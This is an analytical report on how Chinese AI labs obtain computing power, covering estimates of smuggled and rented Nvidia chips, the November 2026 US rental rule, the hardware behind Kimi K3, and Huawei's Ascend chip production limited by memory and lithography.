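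ChinaTalk's estimate uses the CNAS figure for 2024 as its starting point, so it is not an independent check. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

For the *Financial Times* article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, Wu and Olcott (2025) examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals. They found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips were shipped to China in the three months after Washington banned the H20. The most popular was the B200, which was widely available even though no Chinese company could legally import it. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s.

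The highest prominent estimate is from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that "ultimately ended up in China" at more than 1.5 gigawatts, excluding the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of where every AI chip goes, which only paying customers can see.

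The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can power depends on the type of chip. If all the chips were Blackwells, packed as densely as at OpenAI's Abilene site, there would be roughly 500,000, equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s. If they were all H100s, at 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, there would be 1.2 million. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives "up to 1.5 million", which assumes one kilowatt per chip. Even an H100 needs more than that when its share of the server's power is included.

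Three weeks later, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) published evidence from trade statistics in *No Red Flags*. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records where it ships each server, while China records where each server was made, so only China's figures count a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia as trade between the two. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

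At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. With eight Blackwell chips each, they are equivalent to about 550,000 H100s. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for the years up to 2025 gives 1.2 million, close to the SemiAnalysis total. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, and the statistics do not separate smuggled AI servers from licensed ones.

Two senior officials from the Biden administration put the number of banned chips in China at only about 25,000, according to Tom's Hardware. That looks far too low if the Supermicro indictment is even roughly right. The estimates compare as follows:

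| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden officials | Not stated | 25,000 chips | – |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Wu and Olcott | Three months of 2025 | 44,000 H100-equivalents | Given as a minimum |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
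| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | About 1.3 million H100-equivalents | Given as a minimum |

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### What Jensen Huang said about smuggling

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He also argued that Nvidia's largest systems weigh two tons and could not get to China unnoticed, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 AI servers smuggled into China, despite their two-ton weight*.

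In November 2026 a system of that kind turned up in Shanghai. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported Blackwell racks at a data centre with links to Megaspeed. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, said one of them, a GB300 rack, was a sample it had shipped to Malaysia under licence in late 2025. How it reached China is unconfirmed, according to *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

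Unnamed sources, whose account Tom's Hardware summarised, alleged that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. They said smugglers prefer eight-chip servers because they are easier to hide. They also said smugglers set up "phantom" data centres abroad to satisfy Nvidia and the server makers, then took them apart and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia called this "far-fetched" and said it had seen nothing to support it. The allegation does not concern the H800s on which DeepSeek says it trained V3.

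On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Nvidia's belief matters a great deal legally because the crime requires intent, but it does not change how many chips were smuggled.

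### Why Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting gives a Chinese lab the newest chips without a smuggler's mark-up or the risk that the authorities will seize them. It also comes with technical support, whereas Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters. The company renting out the chips gets a large customer, and the contract helps it borrow money for the servers. Nvidia makes a legal sale. A former project manager quoted in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) said that some operators in Southeast Asia bought electricity years ahead and reserved half of it for Chinese clients.

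MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers* retells a *Wall Street Journal* account of how one company trained a model on chips rented in Malaysia. Four engineers flew there from Beijing, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of training data, enough for about 20 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each. The company had spent more than two months preparing the data and code. It rented about 300 Nvidia servers, trained the model on them and took the finished parameters home. If each server held eight chips, that was 2,400 chips, more than in the nine-week training run described earlier. According to OODA Loop, people in the industry told the *Journal* that companies were turning to this option because smuggling had become harder.

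The Malaysian example suggests that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs. The chips need fast links to one another, but the engineers can be anywhere. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre, but that delay would matter only if a lab tried to split one run between Malaysia and China.

ChinaTalk's estimate of just over 1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad is its least certain figure, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known and rumoured projects, most importantly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, then multiplied the total to allow for unknown projects. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers.

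Patel and colleagues argued in November 2026 that the United States should let Chinese labs keep renting chips. American companies earn the profits, and the government can monitor what the labs do and cut them off almost immediately. Chinese companies also have slightly less reason to switch to Chinese chips. However, a lab keeps the models it has already trained, so cutting off its access only delays its next one.

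### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS moved to blacklist in November 2026, is suspected of both renting out chips and smuggling them. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them, in Southeast Asian data centres, to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a related company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor.

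Renting to Alibaba was legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, but whether they met that condition is in doubt. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, and that *New York Times* reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. They heard that most of the directors lived in China. C4ADS traced a complex set of owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed was in effect a Chinese company, it needed a licence to buy the chips, wherever it installed them.

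The evidence of smuggling is thinner. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Huang said the company had "counted every one", but he sounded less sure in his December testimony, when he promised to "get to the bottom of this". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

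Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Grunewald repeats the claim but cautions that some of these may be the same chips that Megaspeed bought.

### Early effects of the November 2026 rule

BIS had been studying overseas rentals since at least August, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese companies expected the rule. They were asking operators to reserve capacity a few days before BIS announced it, according to three unnamed people cited in a Reuters story (summarised in *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

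Suppliers reacted even though companies with existing contracts had 90 days to obtain licences. Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to hold deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. One cloud executive complained that nobody had explained how to apply for a licence. Nanos and colleagues report that banks have frozen loans and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Mustaffa's source thought up to half of the future capacity contracted in Southeast Asia might never open.

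Chinese companies expect to lose computing power. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. It may now give Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, according to four unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story. All three companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

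The same story says that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. The rule had been in force for less than two weeks, so it can explain the delay only if operators cut Z.ai off early or halted capacity that Z.ai was counting on. Moonshot warned that losing overseas chips could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Because a lab's lag grows until its next release, that alone would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Chinese labs have a reason to exaggerate because they want Washington to grant licences, but Tencent gave its warning on an earnings call, where bad news can lower its share price.

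### The chips behind Kimi K3

Outsiders don't know which chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. There are three claims about its hardware, but the best documented one cannot explain how K3 was trained.

| Hardware | Basis for the claim | Could it have trained K3, announced in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 servers, some of them in Thailand | Alleged by a White House official | Possibly |
| 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba | Reported from unnamed sources; Alibaba disputes only the type | Yes |
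| 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, western China | Documented in loan papers that Moonshot disputes | No, because the contract dates from August |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made the allegation and also accused Moonshot of distilling a US model. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). Acquiring the servers without a licence would have broken US rules, but renting them in Thailand was generally legal at the time. According to The Next Web, a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that it could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia but did not say whether it rented or bought them.

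Bloomberg's sources said that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, and several said they were H200s. Alibaba, a major investor in Moonshot, denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement or say which chips it had supplied. The first licensed H200s reached China in August, after K3 came out. If the chips were H200s, they were therefore almost certainly either outside China or in China unlawfully. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent restricted chips abroad from foreign owners and lease them to customers in China.

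The type of chip makes a great difference to what Moonshot could have done. At 30 percent of their peak speed, 20,000 H200s would perform this much computation in 90 days:

20,000 × 3 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 11 times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and about 70 percent of its estimate for GPT-5. The same number of H20s, which Alibaba could have bought legally, would provide only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

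The documents on the B300 servers, also reported by Bloomberg, show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 Supermicro servers for 432 million yuan, or $64.8 million (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The owner, a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The distributor used the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the distributor. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Nvidia and Supermicro both said they do no business with the firms involved, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export licence.

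The servers hold eight B300s each, for a total of 256, roughly equal to 600 H100s. Moonshot could have used them for the reinforcement learning that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, or to serve customers, but they would add little to a cluster of 20,000 H200s.

### How much Chinese training these chips could supply

In ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips make up 53 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Grunewald puts the share at almost half.

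Their share of training capacity is probably higher. More than half of China's legally imported computing power consists of H20s and similar chips, which suit serving better than training. Chinese labs have also seldom trained on Chinese chips. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and developers had trained only two of them on domestic hardware. Without the H20-type chips and the Chinese-made ones, the legal stock shrinks to about 217,000 H100-equivalents, most of them bought before October 2023. Smuggled and rented chips then account for most of what remains:

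1,478,000 ÷ (1,478,000 + 217,000) ≈ 87%

This is an upper limit, since Tencent trained a large model on H20s and companies also use rented chips to serve customers. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. They left out rented chips, and Blackwells had barely begun to ship by then.

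If half or more of Chinese training capacity came from chips that the controls were meant to keep from Chinese labs, the controls were much weaker in practice than on paper. K3's short lag is then poor evidence that a lab can keep up without advanced American chips, because Moonshot probably had thousands of them.

However, Chinese labs seem to pay a lot for these chips. Bloomberg estimated that the rent in the Qingyang documents was about 350 percent above the US rate, so the same servers would have cost about $14 million in the United States instead of $64.8 million. The global memory shortage cannot explain the difference, because it raises American prices too. In 2024, by contrast, Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks.

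A single disputed contract is weak evidence for a price, and some of the scarcity in China comes from Beijing's own limits on Nvidia imports. But the other evidence also shows that Chinese companies could get the chips, though they had to spend more money and time than their American rivals. Tencent planned to spend billions of dollars on Nvidia chips in 2027 although it could buy from Huawei, and another company spent two months preparing to train a model in Malaysia.

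## Chips made in China

If Washington enforces the November 2026 rental rule strictly, Chinese labs will depend much more on chips made in China. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled and can no longer buy legally.

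### Huawei's Ascend chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei has sold Ascend chips since 2019. The table compares each chip's speed with an H100's, using 8-bit arithmetic for most chips and 16-bit arithmetic for the 910B and 910C. The entries for the last two Ascend chips are based on Huawei's plans.

| Chip | Year | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
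| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.3 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 or 96 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 1.0 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2.0 | 288 | 14.4 |

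Huawei expects the 970 to come close to the speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei's chips are about four years behind. The gap is wider in 4-bit arithmetic, which labs increasingly use to run models. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950 at this, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will be about 17 times as fast. The B300's memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's.

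Ascend chips also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with the 79 percent implied by its specifications.

Huawei's chips used to be better value. The 910B had a third of the H100's speed at a third of the price, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, a $40,000 B300 would do 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. But by September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. That would raise the B300's lead to more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei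 had raised the price by 20 to 50 percent in two months because memory was scarce.

### Printing processors without EUV

SMIC makes Huawei's processors without the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses. Its immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. The longer wavelength can't print the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC uses multipatterning, which splits the pattern for a layer into several parts and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure takes machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip.

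SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only 20 percent. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030.

Multipatterning probably also lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, as TrendForce (2025) reported. Large chips suffer most. If defects are scattered evenly over the wafer, the chance that a die (one piece of silicon cut from the wafer) has none is:

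yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

SMIC's yields are secret. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that 70 percent of Huawei's phone processors work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. The same defect rate gives these results for Ascend chips, which contain two processor dies each:

| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die (square millimetres) | 665 | 400 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
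| Finished chips per wafer | 9 | 31 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 7 | 16 |

The 950 is slower than the 910C, which the Council on Foreign Relations took as a sign that SMIC was struggling. The calculation supports that reading, but it also shows that the slower chip makes sense, because its smaller dies give Huawei about twice as much computing power from each wafer.

Memory limits Huawei's output of AI chips before SMIC's wafer capacity does. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A third of that capacity would be enough for more than 2 million of Huawei's 910C chips a year, even at a yield of 18 percent, though SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for other AI designers.

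### Dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei could at first get Ascend dies from TSMC instead of relying on SMIC. TSMC made about 2.9 million of them in 2023 and 2024 for an intermediary, apparently without knowing that they would go to Huawei. Epoch AI names the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip company that has denied doing business with Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames TSMC for failing to carry out basic checks and estimates that the dies amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents.

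Those dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 chips shipped in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. These chips needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips failed during assembly. SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so nobody outside Huawei knows the exact mix. But much of the computing power that analysts count as Chinese-made probably came from dies made in Taiwan.

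Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026. The January 2025 due-diligence rule makes it harder for Huawei to get more the same way.

### How many accelerators a stock of memory allows

Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US restrictions of December 2024 had been expected for months, and suppliers had from 2 December to the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese buyers accumulated 13 million stacks in total, each holding 16 gigabytes.

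A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so it needs eight stacks:

13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

In practice the stock yields fewer chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 20 percent of chips fail when the memory is joined to the processor. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs from this memory:

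stacks used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after losses. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because Huawei probably used some smuggled memory in 2025 and saved part of its stock.

One smuggling method exploited the exemption for HBM already packaged with a processor. Two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sold packages with non-working processors to China so that buyers could recover the HBM. Epoch AI estimates the volume from unexplained jumps in the distributors' monthly revenue, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

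### Memory from Chinese factories

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips and its main hope for HBM. HBM is a stack of memory dies with thousands of tiny vertical connections running through them, and one bad die or joint can spoil the stack. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, put the yield at 20 to 30 percent in October. Companies don't normally start production at yields that low, so the decision shows how badly Chinese chip designers need memory.

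Patel and colleagues had expected Chinese factories to supply only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought slower kinds of memory were unsuitable for leading models, so they expected Huawei's output to fall. Instead, Huawei designed the 950PR around memory it could get, which seems to be close to the low-power memory in phones. This memory is half as fast as the 910C's, so Huawei sells the chip for reading long prompts, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed. Huawei reserves HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing replies.

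Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 therefore combines several kinds of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40 percent of the computing power depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out before the end of the year. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier.

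If CXMT expands as quickly as it plans and Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equal to about 1 million H100s in 2028, which would be 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

### Assembly

Packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, is a relative strength for China. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done this work for foreign chipmakers for decades.

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs and can do arithmetic about as fast as 300 H100s. Nvidia's standard Blackwell system links 72 chips and matches about 165 H100s, but it fits in one rack, while CloudMatrix fills 16. Huawei's next system is meant to connect 8,192 chips. At that size, chips far apart have to share connections, so performance will depend on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips. Even these systems may contain foreign parts, since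 Patel and colleagues believe TSMC made Huawei's network switches for shell companies.

Huawei also plans to stack one processor on top of another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Stacking lowers yield because both layers have to work. If 70 percent of phone processors work, about half of the stacked pairs would. At the same defect rate, only about 1 percent of stacked pairs of 800-square-millimetre AI processors would work. Huawei is starting with phones and does not expect to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030.

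### Machines bought ahead of the rules

SMIC and CXMT can keep expanding because they bought so many foreign machines, often before Japan and the Netherlands matched new US controls. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the US to add it to the Entity List, which did not happen. Huawei, which is building its own factories, bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024, spending $7.3 billion.

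Trade data show the same pattern. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, used monthly data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports covered by the US controls with exports of other products and to other destinations, before and after each round of rules. US chip exports to China fell by 21 percent. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year, and the European Union's more than doubled.

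Some of that increase might have happened without the controls. China was already building many factories for older kinds of chips, and this comparison doesn't separate their orders from those caused by the controls. But the largest increase followed the rules of late 2023, which fits stockpiling.

### How far the estimates of output disagree

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four, even for 2025. The H100-equivalents in the table, except for Epoch AI's figure, are conversions based on the chips' speeds.

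| Source | Year | Huawei AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all of China) | 2025 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | 240,000 to 320,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | 570,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 200,000 to 240,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources (910C only) | 2026 | 600,000 | 470,000 |
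| Council on Foreign Relations | 2026 | 1 million | 650,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Bloomberg's figure comes from the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog post *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025. That is far below Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000 for the same year, but close to their forecast for 2026.

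The higher figures for 2025 are more convincing because Huawei had enough TSMC dies and foreign memory to make that many chips, and customers wanted them. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both estimate about 800,000, but Epoch AI's estimate is not independent confirmation because it uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the HBM stockpile and CXMT's expansion.

Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs only AI chips, is the best-known of Huawei's Chinese rivals. Goldman Sachs expected it to make 142,000 chips in 2025, and Bloomberg's sources said it was aiming for 500,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*. If each chip is as fast as Nvidia's A100, 500,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s. Cambricon may miss the target. It competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs large amounts of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon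 targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, and TrendForce warned that mass production of its next chip could slip to the second half of the year.

Alibaba, Baidu, MetaX and others make fewer AI chips than Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's production, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is roughly half the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025.

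### What labs have trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has trained large models on its own chips. In April 2025 it reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice the compute behind DeepSeek's R1 and about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If the chips were 910Bs running at 30 percent of peak speed, the run took about five months. Ascend chips can therefore handle a large training run, at least when the company that designed them and wrote their software does the training.

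Other companies have found it harder to train models on Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues also report that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Software is a large part of the problem. Nvidia's CUDA, the software layer through which programs use its chips, has had almost two decades of improvements driven by the most demanding users. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018. Older Ascend chips also needed programs written in a different style from Nvidia's, so labs had to adapt their existing code. Huawei changed this in the Ascend 950, but the extra circuits take up space on a die it was trying to shrink.

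Good software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. In one SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced almost five times as many tokens per second with one serving program as with another.

Z.ai has a particular reason to try domestic chips, because the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025. A year later, Z.ai announced that it had trained GLM-Image, a small image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. Several news outlets reported that it had also trained GLM-5, a much larger language model, on Huawei hardware, but the company's announcement mentioned Chinese chips only for running the model. Z.ai's next model was delayed after the November 2026 rule, which suggests that the company still depended on Nvidia chips abroad.

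Labs have made more progress using Chinese chips to run finished models than to train new ones. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, supports Huawei's Ascend chips. Serving users is easier than training because each group of chips can work independently, and a fault interrupts a few conversations instead of a run that thousands of chips share. Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If Ascend chips take over more of the serving, labs can keep their Nvidia chips for training.

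### Whether the controls built this industry

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. China once provided up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers will hold half of the domestic AI chip market in 2026, as CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports.

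Customers also help improve the product. When a leading lab uses Ascend chips, it finds faults that Huawei can fix in its CANN software or in the next chip. Nvidia built much of its lead this way. Without the controls, few Chinese labs would have put up with Huawei's software while they could buy H100s.

China's chip programme is older than the US controls. Beijing followed its 2014 chip plan with Made in China 2025, a broader industrial strategy, and Huawei was selling Ascend chips three years before the controls began in October 2022. The state has continued to fund the expansion. A national chip fund launched in May 2024 put $2 billion into CXMT, although the controls may have been part of the motive by then. Beijing's own curbs on Nvidia chips also protect Huawei's market.

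Huawei also cannot make enough chips to replace the ones Nvidia no longer sells. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August 2026 and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. When memory limits production, extra demand raises Huawei's prices but not its output. The extra profit can pay for new factories, but these will take years to build and need machines that the United States and its allies restrict.

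Patel and colleagues estimated how much the memory controls limit Huawei's chip production. They calculated that with enough HBM for every available processor die, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Those would equal about 4 million H100s, more than four times what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will actually make. Their figure is probably too high, because Huawei would have needed 40 million stacks of HBM during a global shortage. But the Chinese government evidently agreed that HBM was a bottleneck, since in trade talks in 2025 it asked the US to relax the controls on it.

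The controls have increased demand for Chinese AI chips while reducing the number that China can make. Huawei already sells every AI chip it makes, so the limits on supply have mattered more so far. This could change around 2030 if CXMT's expansion succeeds. Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than Nvidia is producing in 2026.

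### Studies of research and patents

The strongest evidence that export controls make Chinese companies innovate more comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods that could have military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only products BIS had dropped.

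Relative to the second group, the affected companies increased their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Their Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased patent applications in the relevant technologies by 361 percent. BIS dropped products partly because they had less military value or were available elsewhere, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But Liu and colleagues controlled for earlier growth and patenting, and found similar results with other methods of matching the companies.

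Studies of the Entity List are less consistent. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) matched Chinese companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with similar companies that were not. Listed companies filed 9.9 percent fewer patents afterwards, or 14 percent fewer after adjusting for how often they were cited. The decline was concentrated among companies that had worked with American inventors. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced a company's revenue by 58 percent and its workforce by 33 percent, but did not make it more likely to become insolvent. The paper also cites four studies in which listed companies increased their research or patenting.

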